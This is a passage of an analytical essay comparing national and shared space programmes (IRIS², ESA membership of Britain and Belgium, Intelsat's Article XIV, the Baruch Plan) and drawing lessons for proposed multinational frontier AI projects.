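Another objection is that Germany would weaken the customer base for IRIS². Most of a satellite network's cost is the same however many customers use it. Suppose a country that would have bought a fifth of the capacity stays away. If no other buyer replaces it, the remaining customers must pay 25% more to cover the same cost. Germany has one of the EU's largest defence budgets, and SES hopes governments will be among its buyers.

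However, there may be enough demand for both systems. The Commission has just increased secure capacity by more than half, which suggests that governments wanted more than the original design could supply. If European armies keep buying more drones and sensors, they could use all of IRIS²'s capacity even without Germany as a customer.

### When a national system takes money or customers

A national system is most likely to take money from a shared one when contributions are voluntary and the same budget pays for both. H-Sat met both conditions, because France and Germany could decline to join and paid for TV-SAT and TDF from the same budgets as their ESA contributions. Germany cannot opt out of funding IRIS², because it helps pay for the project through its compulsory payments to the EU budget. It could still refuse to make a voluntary contribution like those Poland, Hungary and Spain have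 offered, or argue for a smaller EU space budget after 2027.

Whether a national system takes customers from a shared project depends on what the project sells. ESA hoped that firms would sell copies of H-Sat and Olympus, so it lost when the Franco-German design won an export contract. It did not lose German viewers to TV-SAT, because Germany had its own television channels and ESA had no rival service. IRIS² will sell communications, so it may lose a customer each time an army uses its own network. That risk would grow if Germany sold capacity to its allies. OHB and Rheinmetall have set up a joint company that wants to operate networks and sees possible partnerships within NATO.

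A national system can add capacity to a shared one. Breaking Defense reports that Spain has two new military communications satellites and plans to offer some of their bandwidth to GOVSATCOM, an EU scheme that pools national satellite capacity for government users. Spain is also planning one of the largest national investments in IRIS². Germany could similarly open part of its network to other governments in emergencies and buy IRIS² services as a backup. It would still pay for some duplication, but IRIS² would keep a large customer and gain reserve capacity.

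## Does membership replace national programmes or add to them?

France, Germany and Italy each kept a national agency and national satellites, so none of them can show how ESA membership works for a country with neither. Britain and Belgium are closer to that case, because both send most of their civil space money through ESA and run only small civil programmes of their own.

### Britain and Belgium

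In October 1971 a British rocket called Black Arrow carried a small satellite, Prospero, into orbit from Woomera, Australia. This made Britain the sixth country to launch a satellite on its own rocket, according to the OECD. The government had cancelled Black Arrow three months earlier because it expected American Scout rockets to launch its few planned satellites more cheaply. It allowed one more flight because the rocket was already on its way to Australia. ESA did not yet exist and ministers had not approved Ariane, so Britain had no European rocket to replace Black Arrow.

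In *Co-operation between European space research institutes*, Galley (1994) called Britain "a minor player" in ESA's rocket programmes. Galley, a French parliamentarian, was reporting to the assembly of the Western European Union, a now-defunct defence alliance. He put Britain's civil space budget at £160 million, with 60% going to ESA. The British space centre had about 230 staff, compared with 2,446 at France's CNES. The ESA share has since risen to 70–75% of the UK Space Agency's annual budget, according to an evaluation by the research institute RAND Europe.

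Britain has got a good deal from a small civil space budget, which was £762 million in 2025, or 0.025% of GDP, compared with an OECD average of 0.065%. ESA gave British scientists and firms work on missions that Britain would not have paid for alone, including work on the radar and an infrared instrument for ERS-1. Payload reports that RAND Europe found an economic benefit of about £7.50 for every pound Britain put into ESA. That is a high return, but it does not show whether the same pound would have earned more or less in a national programme.

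Britain lost its own way into orbit and is now paying to get one back. Its September 2026 space strategy includes £30 million for the SaxaVord spaceport in Shetland and £148 million for European rocket development, according to Airforce Technology's *New UK space strategy targets orbital threats*.

Belgium has never had a national space agency. Its science policy office, BELSPO, manages its ESA membership. *The economic importance of the ESA funded Belgian space economy* (Teirlinck, 2025) reports that ESA receives nearly 90% of federal space money. Belgium's annual payment rose from about €190 million in 2015 to €284 million in 2025, and the country usually ranks fifth or sixth among contributors. Between 2021 and 2024, ESA awarded about €194 million a year to 110 Belgian firms, 18 research institutes and 11 universities.

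Belgium has also led small missions inside ESA. Proba-V, a Belgian-built satellite launched in 2013, continued the record of global plant cover that an instrument on France's SPOT 4 satellite had begun. Belgium had also helped develop that instrument.

But Belgian firms get little national money for space research. In Teirlinck's survey, ESA paid for nearly half of the research on rockets, satellites and ground equipment at the largest private recipients, while the Belgian government's national funds paid for 4%. At the smaller recipients, ESA paid for about two-thirds and national funds for less than 1%. If ESA ended a programme, Belgium would have almost no national budget to keep the engineers together.

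Teirlinck also calculates that the firms' space turnover in 2024, €713.5 million, was nearly six times what ESA paid them, and calls this ratio a multiplier. But the survey covered only organisations that ESA funds, and it can't show how much of their other business they owe to ESA. After inflation, their 2024 turnover was about €100 million lower than in 2020.

### What each explanation predicts

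If ESA membership replaces national programmes, national spending should fall as spending on ESA rises. If national programmes supplement ESA, national spending should go to fields where ESA does little. If governments use national programmes to hedge against relying on ESA, national spending should go to the fields ESA already works in, and it should rise after events that reduce governments' trust in working through ESA.

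A fourth explanation is bargaining inside ESA. A government with its own engineers can judge whether ESA's cost estimates are sound, and it can credibly threaten to build something alone. A national agency could be worth its cost even if its satellites duplicated ESA's, because it would get the state better terms in the shared programme. If this is right, we would expect countries with strong agencies to lead the big projects and to win concessions when they threaten to leave.

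More than one explanation can fit the same satellite.

### Thirty years of budgets

Long spending series are hard to find because governments keep changing what they count, but Galley's figures for 1994 allow a rough comparison over three decades.

| Country | ESA share in 1994 | Recent ESA share | Budget covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 74% | 79% (2024) | Money managed by the space agency |
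| France | about 57% | 59% (2026 bill) | State funding for CNES in 1994, main space budget line in 2026 |
| United Kingdom | 60% | 70–75% | National space centre in 1994, UK Space Agency now |

Galley puts ESA's share for France at 48%, but he divides by CNES's whole budget of 11 billion francs, which included money the agency earned. The state provided about 9.2 billion francs. If the ESA contribution came entirely from that, ESA's share was about 57%, almost the same as today.

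Germany's national programme had about DM 356 million in 1994. German consumer prices have risen by roughly 70% since then, so that is about €310 million in 2024 money. The programme received €331 million in 2024. Over the same period, Germany's payments to ESA grew by about 40% after inflation. Germany therefore put nearly all of its extra civil space money into ESA and kept its national programme at about the same size.

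If membership replaced national programmes, national spending should have fallen, and it didn't, at least between those two years. Britain's national spending has probably grown as well. Its total civil space budget has more than doubled in real terms since 1994, so a smaller national share can still be a larger sum. However, the recent total also includes weather satellites and Copernicus.

Over shorter periods, a country's national space spending sometimes falls while its ESA contribution rises, as in France between 2024 and 2026. But CNES was postponing projects to save money, and ESA did not take them over, so spending figures can show the same pattern whether or not ESA is replacing national programmes.

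The supplement explanation fits the evidence better, mainly because of military spending. The OECD puts military programmes at 25% of French government space spending in 2025, and Germany plans to spend far more on military space than on its national civil programme. Britain kept its Skynet military communications satellites even when it was doing little else at home. Its new strategy provides £7.8 billion up to 2030, almost half of it for communications, including Skynet (£2.8 billion), and for surveillance and protecting satellites (£880 million).

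Belgium is now moving the same way. It pledged €1,109 million to ESA at Bremen, up from €947 million in 2022, according to BELSPO's *ESA Council at ministerial level* (2025), a briefing for Belgian space organisations. The defence ministry supplied €168 million of this, so the civil pledge fell slightly. The ministry also plans to invest €617 million in space between 2026 and 2034, and its priorities include a "sovereign" group of reconnaissance satellites by 2030.

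Some British spending fits none of the explanations well. In March 2026 the government allocated more than £500 million to national civil programmes, on top of £1.7 billion for ESA, according to the UK Space Agency's *Space firms to scale-up and thrive in Britain with government backing*. The largest item was £105 million for servicing and manufacturing in orbit. In October the agency announced a spacecraft costing more than £60 million to remove two dead satellites, although ESA is preparing its own debris-removal mission. The UK Space Agency's *World-first mission puts UK expertise to work to help clean up space* gives the prospect of a billion-dollar industry as one reason. Britain is spending in ESA's own field to win a market for its firms, and shows no sign of distrusting ESA.

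### The cases compared

| National activity | Replacement | Supplement | Hedge | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamant rocket, France | Yes, by Ariane | No | No | Yes, France led Ariane |
| Black Arrow rocket, Britain | No, it ended before Ariane began | No | No | Britain gave up a possible asset |
| SPOT satellites, France | Partly, after decades | Yes | Partly, for military skills | Little evidence |
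| TV-SAT, Germany | No | No, H-Sat would have covered it | Little evidence | No, Germany left |
| Vega rocket, Italy | Yes, at Italy's request | No | Briefly, when ESA dropped it | Yes, Italy's threat worked |
| SAR-Lupe satellites, Germany | No | Yes | Yes, against American refusal | Yes, with France outside ESA |
| IRIDE satellites, Italy | No | Yes | Partly | Little evidence |
| SATCOMBw 4 network, Germany | No | Partly | Yes, if IRIS² is late or overloaded | Unclear |

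These are judgements about motive and effect, and someone else could reasonably fill in several cells differently. Both clear replacements are rockets, and each time the country that gave up a national project became the leading contributor to the shared one. I have found no case here in which a large member closed a working national programme so that another country could lead. National observation satellites mostly began as supplements and later became useful for other things.

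Bargaining explains the rocket programmes well. Britain could win concessions in ELDO, and Italy could rescue Vega, because their partners needed what they supplied. Krige and Russo call the European bargains of the early 1970s "package deals". A government needed something to offer in these deals, but it could offer money or engineers. Britain, for example, had no rocket left by 1973 but still got its maritime satellite.

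TV-SAT shows the trouble with a credible alternative, which is that a government may prefer it even when the shared body offers a compromise.

The bargaining explanation also doesn't fully account for Belgium. Belgium gets contracts through geographical return without threatening to leave, and it can lead a satellite project the size of Proba-V without a national agency. An agency like CNES probably matters more for deciding how a large rocket should be designed and who should manage it.

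Galley considered this competition for position a fault in the system. He thought each country was multiplying its efforts to secure the best or largest "slice" of European space activity. He found "a great deal of duplication" in infrastructure, training and the use of Earth observation satellites, but did not estimate its cost. He wanted countries to specialise in what they did best, but he distinguished wasteful overlap from useful parallel research, and he thought taking space policy away from governments was neither realistic nor desirable.

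### When a fallback pays

We can work out roughly when a hedge is worth its cost. Suppose the shared project serves a country's needs with probability $p$. The country can pay $c$ for a national fallback that is worth $F$ if the shared project fails and nothing if it succeeds. The fallback pays when

$$(1-p)F > c$$

Take $F = 60$ and $c = 12$, in any unit of money. If the shared project has a 90% chance of working, the fallback is worth 6 on average and costs 12, so the country should do without it. At 70%, the fallback is worth 18 on average, for a net gain of 6. The break-even point is $p = 0.8$.

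This also explains why France kept no second heavy rocket. If a fallback costs more than $F$, it is never worth keeping, however unreliable the shared project is. A cheap fallback may not be worth keeping either if its $F$ is low. Europe's new small rockets have a low $F$ as a hedge against losing Ariane.

The calculation so far assumes that the fallback leaves the shared project unharmed. But a national programme may take engineers, money or customers from it. Let $S$ be what the shared project is worth to the country when it works, and let $d$ be the amount by which the fallback lowers its chance of working. Without the fallback, the country expects $pS$. With it, the country expects

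$$(p-d)S + (1-p+d)F - c$$

Subtracting one from the other gives a stricter condition:

$$(1-p)F > c + d(S-F)$$

With $S = 100$ and $d = 0.1$, the right-hand side rises from 12 to 16 and the break-even point falls from 0.8 to about 0.73. A country that puts the shared project's chances at 75% would have bought the fallback before this change but should no longer do so.

The partners also lose, and the hedging country has no reason to count their losses. For example, five identical countries might share a project with a 70% chance of success. If one buys a fallback, its expected payoff rises by 2, even after allowing for the damage to the project. The other four each lose 10 because the project's chance of success drops to 60%. That drop makes a fallback more attractive to them, so they buy one too. Once all five have done so, the project has a 20% chance of success and each country's expected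 payoff is 56, compared with 70 if none had hedged.

The result depends heavily on $d$. If each fallback lowered the chance of success by only two percentage points, five fallbacks would bring it down to 60%, and each country could expect 72, so all of them would be better off hedging. A national programme can even make $d$ negative by training people and developing parts that the shared project then uses, as when ESA used SPOT's platform. The French and German departure from H-Sat had the opposite effect.

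Nobody has measured $p$ or $d$ for a real space programme, but the sums are still useful for working out what a critic of duplication needs to show. Besides showing that two satellites do similar work, the critic needs to show that the shared project was likely to succeed, or that the national one reduced its chance of success.

### Why small members pay

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser, 1966) treated NATO's defence as a public good, meaning that every ally benefits from it whether or not it pays. Suppose a warning system costs 100 and is worth 120 to a large country and 40 to a small one. The large country will build it alone if it has to, so the small one can pay nothing and still get its 40. The paper predicted that large allies would pay more than their share and that alliances would provide too little defence overall. NATO's spending figures from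 1964 fitted this fairly well.

ESA fits it much less well. Belgium has 2.8% of the members' combined national income but made about 5% of the pledges at Bremen. Britain's economy is several times larger, but its pledge was well below its share of income. The rules of the mandatory science programme prevent such differences, and Belgium pays exactly 2.8% there. It chose to contribute more than its share to the optional programmes.

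The later joint-product model explains this better. In *Burden Sharing, Strategy, and the Design of NATO* (1980), Todd Sandler and John Forbes argued that military spending produces some benefits that all allies share and others that only the spending country receives. The larger the share of these private benefits, the less reason a country has to rely on its allies to pay. ESA's scientific results are largely a public good, but under geographical return the contracts go to firms in the countries that pay. If Belgium stopped contributing, it could still read the research papers, but its firms would lose the contracts.

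Private benefits don't fully explain how much each country pays. British firms also get contracts in return for British money, yet Britain pays relatively little. Governments also differ in how much they want a space industry. The Brussels Times' *Why is Belgium investing so much money in space exploration?* reports that when Belgium was cutting its research budget, the minister responsible, Vanessa Matz, said it would be "heresy" to cut the ESA contribution at a time of geopolitical tension.

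The same model helps explain which national programmes survive. A government can leave weather satellites to a shared body, because the forecasts are just as good whoever owns the satellite. It can't get secret images, control in a crisis or work for a particular factory by letting its partners spend more. France, Germany and Italy went on paying for those things themselves.

### What officials have called a hedge

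Governments often say that they want to depend less on others. They rarely name ESA as the one they want to depend on less.

In November 2026 Britain and ten other countries, including Germany, Italy and Belgium, signed STARLIFT, a NATO plan for a network of launch sites. The plan supports the British government's aim of "reducing reliance on any single launch provider", according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *UK reaches for stars with NATO space launch plan*. Britain's space strategy also treats its partnership with ESA as critical to its security and trade, according to Mondaq's *Space As The Fifth Domain*.

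The British defence secretary, Wes Streeting, went further in September, telling the UK Space Power Conference in his keynote speech that "Old alliances can no longer be taken for granted." He was talking about military threats from Russia and China, and he did not say which alliances he meant. At Bremen, France's space minister wanted Europe to stop relying on outside suppliers, including American ones. SpaceNews reported that Italy's minister called the United States "our main ally" at the same meeting.

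Governments also give up hedges when they cost too much. Britain had planned its own satellite system for narrowband military communications, which troops use on the move or in difficult terrain. In June 2026 it cancelled the system and decided to buy the service from a company instead, according to Airforce Technology's *UK spend big on SATCOM, but bundle other space capabilities*.

Belgium's defence ministry also has a budgetary reason to prefer military systems. It told firms that it would put a third of one of its research budgets into space and cyber projects only if the money counted towards NATO spending targets. According to BELSPO, a satellite doesn't qualify just because it has military as well as civil uses. Countries may therefore want "sovereign" satellites partly to meet spending targets, and partly because they fear being let down.

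The idea that governments use national programmes as a hedge against ESA itself is mostly an inference. Callisto or IRIDE can reasonably be read that way, because both would be useful if the shared route failed, but the governments that paid for them gave other reasons. Italy came closest to saying so openly when it promised to build Vega "come what may", but it did so only after ESA had dropped the rocket. A government that still needs ESA has little to gain from announcing that it is preparing for ESA to fail, so the lack of such statements is weak evidence that no government is doing so.

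## Intelsat and the Baruch Plan: attempts to restrict members' own programmes

ESA's members could build a rival to almost anything the agency did, because the Convention did not forbid it. Two older schemes were stricter. Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide satellite network for telephone calls and television, at first barred its members from competing with it, then relaxed the rule so that they only had to consult it first. Its restrictions lasted for decades. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946, would have forbidden every country to do dangerous atomic work of its own, but it never took effect.

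### Article XIV

The United States and its partners set up Intelsat in 1964 under an interim agreement. According to *The Legal Commitment of the United States to the INTELSAT System* (Rein and Frank, 1989), American negotiators got all the members to promise not to authorise competing satellites. The other members gave up little at first, because none of them could launch such a satellite. But when governments negotiated a permanent agreement, the Europeans insisted on the right to build a regional system, and the ban was dropped.

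The permanent agreement, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), dates from August 1971. Its preamble still states the goal of "a single global commercial telecommunications satellite system", but Article XIV lets members use separate satellites if they first follow a procedure that depends on the satellite's purpose.

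| Purpose of the separate satellite | Whom the member consults or informs | What they examine |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone, data and television links inside one country | Board of Governors, which mainly represents the largest investors | Technical compatibility |
| The same services between countries | Assembly of Parties, where each government has one vote | Technical compatibility, economic harm and direct links |
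| Specialised services, such as broadcasting to homes or weather observation | Assembly of Parties | Technical compatibility |
| National security only | Nobody | Nothing |

Technical compatibility concerns radio frequencies and positions in orbit, because two satellites close together on the same frequency can interfere with each other's signals. The rule on direct links protected members' ability to reach one another through Intelsat.

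The economic rule was the main restriction. A member planning a separate international system had to consult the others "to avoid significant economic harm to the global system of INTELSAT". Intelsat charged every user the same rate for the same type of service, so revenue from busy routes, such as those across the North Atlantic, helped to pay for quiet ones. If a rival took the busy routes, Intelsat would have to charge everyone else more. The agreement did not define "significant", and governments argued about its meaning for the next twenty years.

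The categories made a large difference to some projects. TDF-1, the French half of the Franco-German television project, broadcast to homes, so it faced only the technical test. *Coordination of a Separate Communications Satellite System Under the INTELSAT Agreements* (Hadar, 1991) notes that Intelsat's Director General had to invite France to start even that procedure in 1982.

### Whether the findings bound anyone

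The Assembly had six months to give its findings, "in the form of recommendations". Hadar, whose law thesis draws on Intelsat's internal papers, concludes that the findings were not legally binding and that the agreement contained no remedy against a member who ignored them.

The duty to consult was binding. If a member skipped the procedure, others could take it to arbitration, and the Assembly could declare that the member had withdrawn from Intelsat. But the duty was hard to enforce, because members had to consult "prior to" setting up a system but had no date by which to start. A government could begin consulting so late that nobody could realistically change the design.

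Article XIV also requires members to use their rights in a way that furthers the preamble's principles. Rein and Frank think a government that went ahead after an unfavourable finding might therefore break the treaty, even though the finding itself was not binding. Rein was a State Department official when the agreement was signed, so his reading deserves attention. But the drafters had deliberately given up the ban on rival systems, and it would be odd if the preamble restored it.

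Intelsat's strongest protection came from the American government. For years, American regulators made telephone companies start using one satellite circuit for every undersea cable circuit they wanted, which guaranteed Intelsat a large share of the traffic. The United States, Intelsat's main sponsor, was also the only member with rockets that could launch this kind of satellite, so a government that wanted to compete with Intelsat had to ask the Americans for a launch.

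### Symphonie

France and Germany were in this position with Symphonie, a communications satellite they had agreed in 1967 to build together. They planned to launch it on Europa II, but that rocket failed on its only flight, in November 1971, and the European partners abandoned it in 1973. The two governments turned to the United States for a launch.

Since 1965 American policy had been not to help other countries build communications satellites outside Intelsat. In September 1971 the State Department offered European ministers somewhat better terms. The United States would launch a European communications satellite if Intelsat had given it a favourable finding under Article XIV. If the finding was unfavourable, the United States would help only if it had itself supported the system, so a recommendation that was not legally binding could still determine whether a satellite was launched.

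The United States insisted that the Symphonie satellites be experimental and carry no commercial traffic. This condition kept Symphonie from taking any of Intelsat's customers. According to Hadar, experimental satellites did not have to go through Intelsat's consultation procedure. American Delta rockets launched the two satellites in December 1974 and August 1975. France and Germany used them for about a decade for tests and demonstrations, but could not sell telephone service on them.

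French officials have cited Symphonie ever since as proof that a country without a rocket does not fully control its satellites. The timing partly supports them, because the arguments over launch terms took place while France was pressing its partners to pay for Ariane. Ministers accepted the rocket in July 1973, before either Symphonie satellite had flown.

But France already wanted a large European rocket, and Europa's failures would have forced a decision anyway. Germany had an equal stake in Symphonie and faced the same American conditions, yet it contributed far less to Ariane. If the conditions had been enough to persuade a government to build a rocket, they should have persuaded Germany too. They probably just made it easier for France to win support for a rocket it already wanted.

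Once Ariane was in service, the United States could no longer stop a European satellite by refusing to launch it. Intelsat also became an Ariane customer, and Rein and Frank report that it relied increasingly on the rocket, especially after the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986.

### How the restriction weakened

The first rival systems belonged to groups of governments. In 1979 Intelsat's Board cleared ESA's ECS telephone satellites, because most of the calls would otherwise have gone by land lines. Intelsat's expected loss was about $0.5 million of television revenue in 1983. In 1980 the Board cleared Arabsat, a network for Arab countries. It expected Arabsat to cost Intelsat about $9 million out of $3.3 billion over seven years.

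Intelsat was already having trouble enforcing the economic test. In 1980, when Algeria wanted to use the Soviet-led Intersputnik network, the Director General warned that a series of small losses could weaken the whole Intelsat system. Intelsat took no concrete measures at the time and let Algeria go ahead. When the Europeans asked to extend ECS to more services in 1982, the Director General declined to support a finding that this would do no significant harm, but the Assembly cleared the extension under what Hadar describes as strong pressure from the European countries.

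The United States had demanded a ban on competitors in 1964, but in the 1980s it began to license them. In November 1984 President Reagan determined that private international satellites were in the national interest, provided that their owners sold capacity on a long-term basis and did not connect it to the public telephone network. His officials calculated that these limits would protect 90% of Intelsat's revenue. The Federal Communications Commission, which licensed American satellites, agreed in 1985. It did not expect to find significant harm unless a rival threatened "INTELSAT's very existence", meaning its ability to keep operating with at least a minimal level of service.

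The US federal appeals court in Washington was more protective of Intelsat. In 1988 it overturned permission for a domestic satellite company to serve Jamaica, ruling that a lower price was not a good enough reason to bypass Intelsat. Rein and Frank thought the same reasoning cast doubt on Reagan's decision, but no court had reviewed that decision when they wrote.

Intelsat cleared PanAmSat, a private American satellite, in 1987. It estimated that services between the United States and Peru would cost it up to 0.9% of its revenue. Astra, the Luxembourg television satellite, was a harder case because Intelsat expected to lose 3.1% of its revenue to it, including more than a quarter of what it hoped to earn from television. Earlier rivals already accounted for 3.6%, which brought the total to 6.7%. Astra still passed. An Intelsat study had suggested that losses might not be significant if one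 system took less than 5% of revenue and all of them together took no more than 10%.

Hadar knew of only one case in which the Board found that a system would do significant economic harm. The case was Orion, a private system linking North America and Western Europe, which the Board ruled on in June 1989. The American and British members rejected the finding. The project's backers promised to stay off the public telephone networks and to limit international use to the equivalent of 33 standard transponders, the satellite units that receive signals and send them back to Earth. The first Orion satellite went into orbit in 1994.

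In 1990 Intelsat relaxed the test again by assuming that a system did no significant harm if it stayed off the public telephone network and used no more than thirty of these transponders. It based this threshold on Orion, so a system almost as big as the only one it had objected to could now avoid a full economic assessment. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

By the end of the 1980s, Article XIV had largely failed to prevent members from running separate systems. The members who judged each other's satellites often had plans of their own, so they had good reason to be lenient. They also looked at one system at a time, and the loss to Intelsat from each seemed small. The outcome was not necessarily bad, since customers got more choice and Intelsat had fifteen satellites in service by 1991.

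### What the Baruch Plan would have banned

On 14 June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Williams (2005) calls the plan revolutionary. It grew out of a report that a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had written that spring. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied much of the report's technical thinking.

The report pointed out that a plant making reactor fuel can often make bomb material too, so inspectors visiting a national plant would have to work out what its owner intended. It therefore proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and run the plants that could produce bomb material. The authority would also research atomic explosives, so that it always knew at least as much as anyone trying to cheat. States could still do less dangerous work under licence,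 such as making radioactive materials for medicine.

This would make inspection much easier. Any national plant for enriching uranium would break the rules, so inspectors would not need to judge what it was for. The report also proposed spreading the authority's plants among several countries, to give every large country a hedge in case another broke the ban. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would know at once and could seize the plants on theirs.

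According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, the Acheson-Lilienthal report relied on openness and co-operation to enforce its rules, not on immediate punishment. Baruch added penalties and wanted to stop the five permanent members of the UN Security Council from using their veto to protect themselves or any other country that broke the rules.

### Why the Soviet Union refused

The American plan would have taken effect in stages. Countries would first agree on the authority, its powers and the penalties. The authority would then survey the world's uranium and begin inspections. The United States would stop making bombs and get rid of the ones it had only when the system was working. It had about nine bombs in mid-1946, and no other country had any.

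Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and they would work out the controls separately. The Soviet Union would keep its veto.

Baruch's plan put inspection before disarmament and Gromyko's put disarmament first, and each order left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, foreign inspectors would learn where Soviet mines and factories were while the United States still had its bombs. If the process then broke down, the Americans would keep their monopoly and have a better list of targets. Gromyko's plan required the United States to disarm before anyone could check for a secret Soviet bomb programme, which did exist.

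*you need to know about the baruch plan*, a June 2026 LessWrong forum post, calls the American half of the bargain "a pinky promise". That is a little harsh, because a treaty would have set out the stages. But the United States could count on most votes at the United Nations in 1946, so friendly states would probably have decided when each stage was complete. The veto was the Soviet Union's main protection against that majority, and Baruch wanted to remove it for atomic matters. The authority would also have had a say in the Soviet nuclear power industry.

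Stalin had a stronger reason to refuse, because he wanted a bomb. He had made the Soviet project a top priority in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan.

In December 1946 the commission approved a version of the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. Talks dragged on, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb.

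### Could any version have passed?

Historians disagree about who was to blame for the Baruch Plan's failure, and about whether to assign blame at all. The foreword to *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US House Foreign Affairs Committee, calls the plan an early and serious attempt at control. Gregg Herken was more critical of Washington in *The Winning Weapon* (1980). He argued that American leaders had little reason to compromise because they expected their nuclear monopoly to last much longer than it did.

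Barton Bernstein's *The Quest for Security* (1974) attributed the failure to both governments, since neither would take the risks the other needed it to take. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), written with access to much more Soviet material, described Stalin as determined to break the American nuclear monopoly. On that account, even a version without Baruch's changes would have had little chance of success.

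The United States and the Soviet Union probably could not have agreed on any version of the Baruch Plan. Removing the penalties would have met one Soviet objection, but Stalin would still not have let foreigners run Soviet uranium plants. The United States never tested him by offering to stop making bombs at the start of the plan instead of the end, so the evidence can't rule out a deal completely. It is also unclear whether the US Senate would have approved one.

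### The two restrictions compared

| | Intelsat, 1964 terms | Intelsat, 1971 terms | Baruch Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members gave up | Rival satellite systems | The right to build one without consulting the others | All dangerous atomic work |
| Who enforced it | Mainly the United States, which controlled launches | The same, until Ariane flew, then only pressure from other members | An international authority, with penalties that no state could veto |
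| What a country lost by staying out | A share in the network and its decisions | The same, though it could still buy the service | Protection from the American bomb, until it built its own |
| Effect on national capability | Held back rivals and helped the case for Ariane | Slowed a few projects | None, as it never took effect |

Intelsat's ban worked only while the other members were unable to break it. Europe negotiated an end to the ban once it could build satellites, and the United States could no longer enforce the remaining restrictions after Europe could also launch them.

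A holdout also mattered much less to Intelsat than to the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up Intersputnik with its allies in 1971. Intelsat lost some possible customers but still worked well for everyone else. An atomic ban without the Soviet Union would have been nearly useless, because the countries that joined would have given up their own programmes while the country they feared most continued with its own. The Soviet Union could therefore defeat the plan just by declining to join.

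Refusing a country a technology can provoke it more than asking it to share one. In August 1946 Congress cut Britain off from American atomic secrets, although British scientists had helped to build the first bombs. In January 1947 British ministers decided to make their own, and they tested it in 1952. Britain might well have wanted a bomb anyway, just as France wanted a rocket before Symphonie, but each government had seen an ally withhold something it needed.

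### What writers on AI have taken from them

The research organisation Forethought thinks Intelsat is a neglected model for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. Its paper *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) points out that most comparisons are with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or CERN, the European physics laboratory. But people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes, and Intelsat was a commercial project.

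Intelsat shows that governments can jointly own an important new technology and make it work. Members' votes on its Board were weighted by how much they used the satellites, but none could cast more than 40% of the vote, so a large user had strong influence without outright control. A leading country might accept similar terms for AI more readily than ESA's rule of one vote per member.

Intelsat is a weaker model for keeping members from competing. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* draws heavily on it and proposes that the project have a monopoly on developing AGI, either in law or in practice. Intelsat's members dropped their promise not to compete after seven years. The restraint that remained depended on American rockets, and Ariane ended that advantage within another decade. A shared AI project would need to control something just as scarce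 for long enough to matter. Intelsat also judged rivals by how much revenue they would take, which is not a useful test if the worry is that a rival's system might be dangerous.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the attempts to control atomic energy between 1944 and 1951 for lessons about other powerful technologies. It finds that radical schemes can win broad support, though some of that support may be shallow or cynical. This fits the Baruch Plan, which won ten votes at the United Nations while the American military kept building bombs. According to BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in world politics help such proposals.

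The Baruch Plan is a single case and it failed, so it is better evidence of how governments come to discuss a ban than of how they come to accept one. The atomic case also had an advantage that AI may lack. Everyone in the room with Baruch knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki ten months earlier, but according to the BlueDot passage, a future technology may do no such visible harm before governments have to decide how to control it.

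## Proposals for a shared AI project and what they let members do alone

Frontier AI means the most capable models of the day, so a model leaves the frontier when better ones appear. Limiting frontier AI requires a measure that works before a model exists. Proposals usually rely on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to create a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, at about $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP and GPT-4, trained in 2022, at $2 \times 10^{25}$, ten thousand times as much. He thinks another increase of that size is possible by 2030.

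Models on this scale need thousands of specialised chips, which few governments could pay for alone. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, project that between 2025 and 2028 the cost of the leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion to $6.6 billion, and the cost of the leading cluster of chips from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. They extrapolate these figures from past growth rates and advise caution in using them. A laboratory that wanted to stay at the frontier would also have to pay for many experiments and repeat the spending for each new generation of models. High costs were also the first reason given in the ESA Convention for pooling resources.

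### A partnership of mid-sized powers

Abecassis and his 28 co-authors, who include the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, want "AI bridge powers" to build frontier models together. These are countries with good researchers and some computing power, but not enough to keep up alone. The proposal doesn't list members. It puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. A country that can't build frontier models can buy foreign ones, which the supplier may cut off, or it can use less AI and fall behind. The partnership is meant to give members a way out of that choice.

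Abecassis and colleagues compare four ways for a government to get frontier AI. It can buy access to closed foreign models, use open models that anyone may download, back a "national champion" (a favoured domestic company) or join a multinational partnership. They rate national champions as behind the frontier, expensive for each country and wasteful because every country builds the same infrastructure. They rate only the partnership well on all three of competitiveness, sovereignty and cost. But they are arguing for the partnership, and their ratings assume it works. A partnership delayed for years by disputes over where to put the computers would score much worse.

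The proposal for a shared AI project relies on incentives and has no rule against national frontier programmes. Countries could join at different levels, and core members would keep their "strategic autonomy". If domestic companies had cheap, guaranteed access to the shared model, they could concentrate on adapting it and building products with it. Some national programmes might then end because they were no longer needed, as national weather satellite programmes can when a shared service works well.

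Members could contribute money, computers, data or staff, and might receive licences in proportion, similar to ESA's geographical return. Some of the computing could stay in national centres, networked but controlled by their governments. A government that left the project would keep its machines and could use them for its own programme.

The partnership would itself depend on American chips, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge, much as Symphonie depended on American rockets.

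### A European "CERN for AI"

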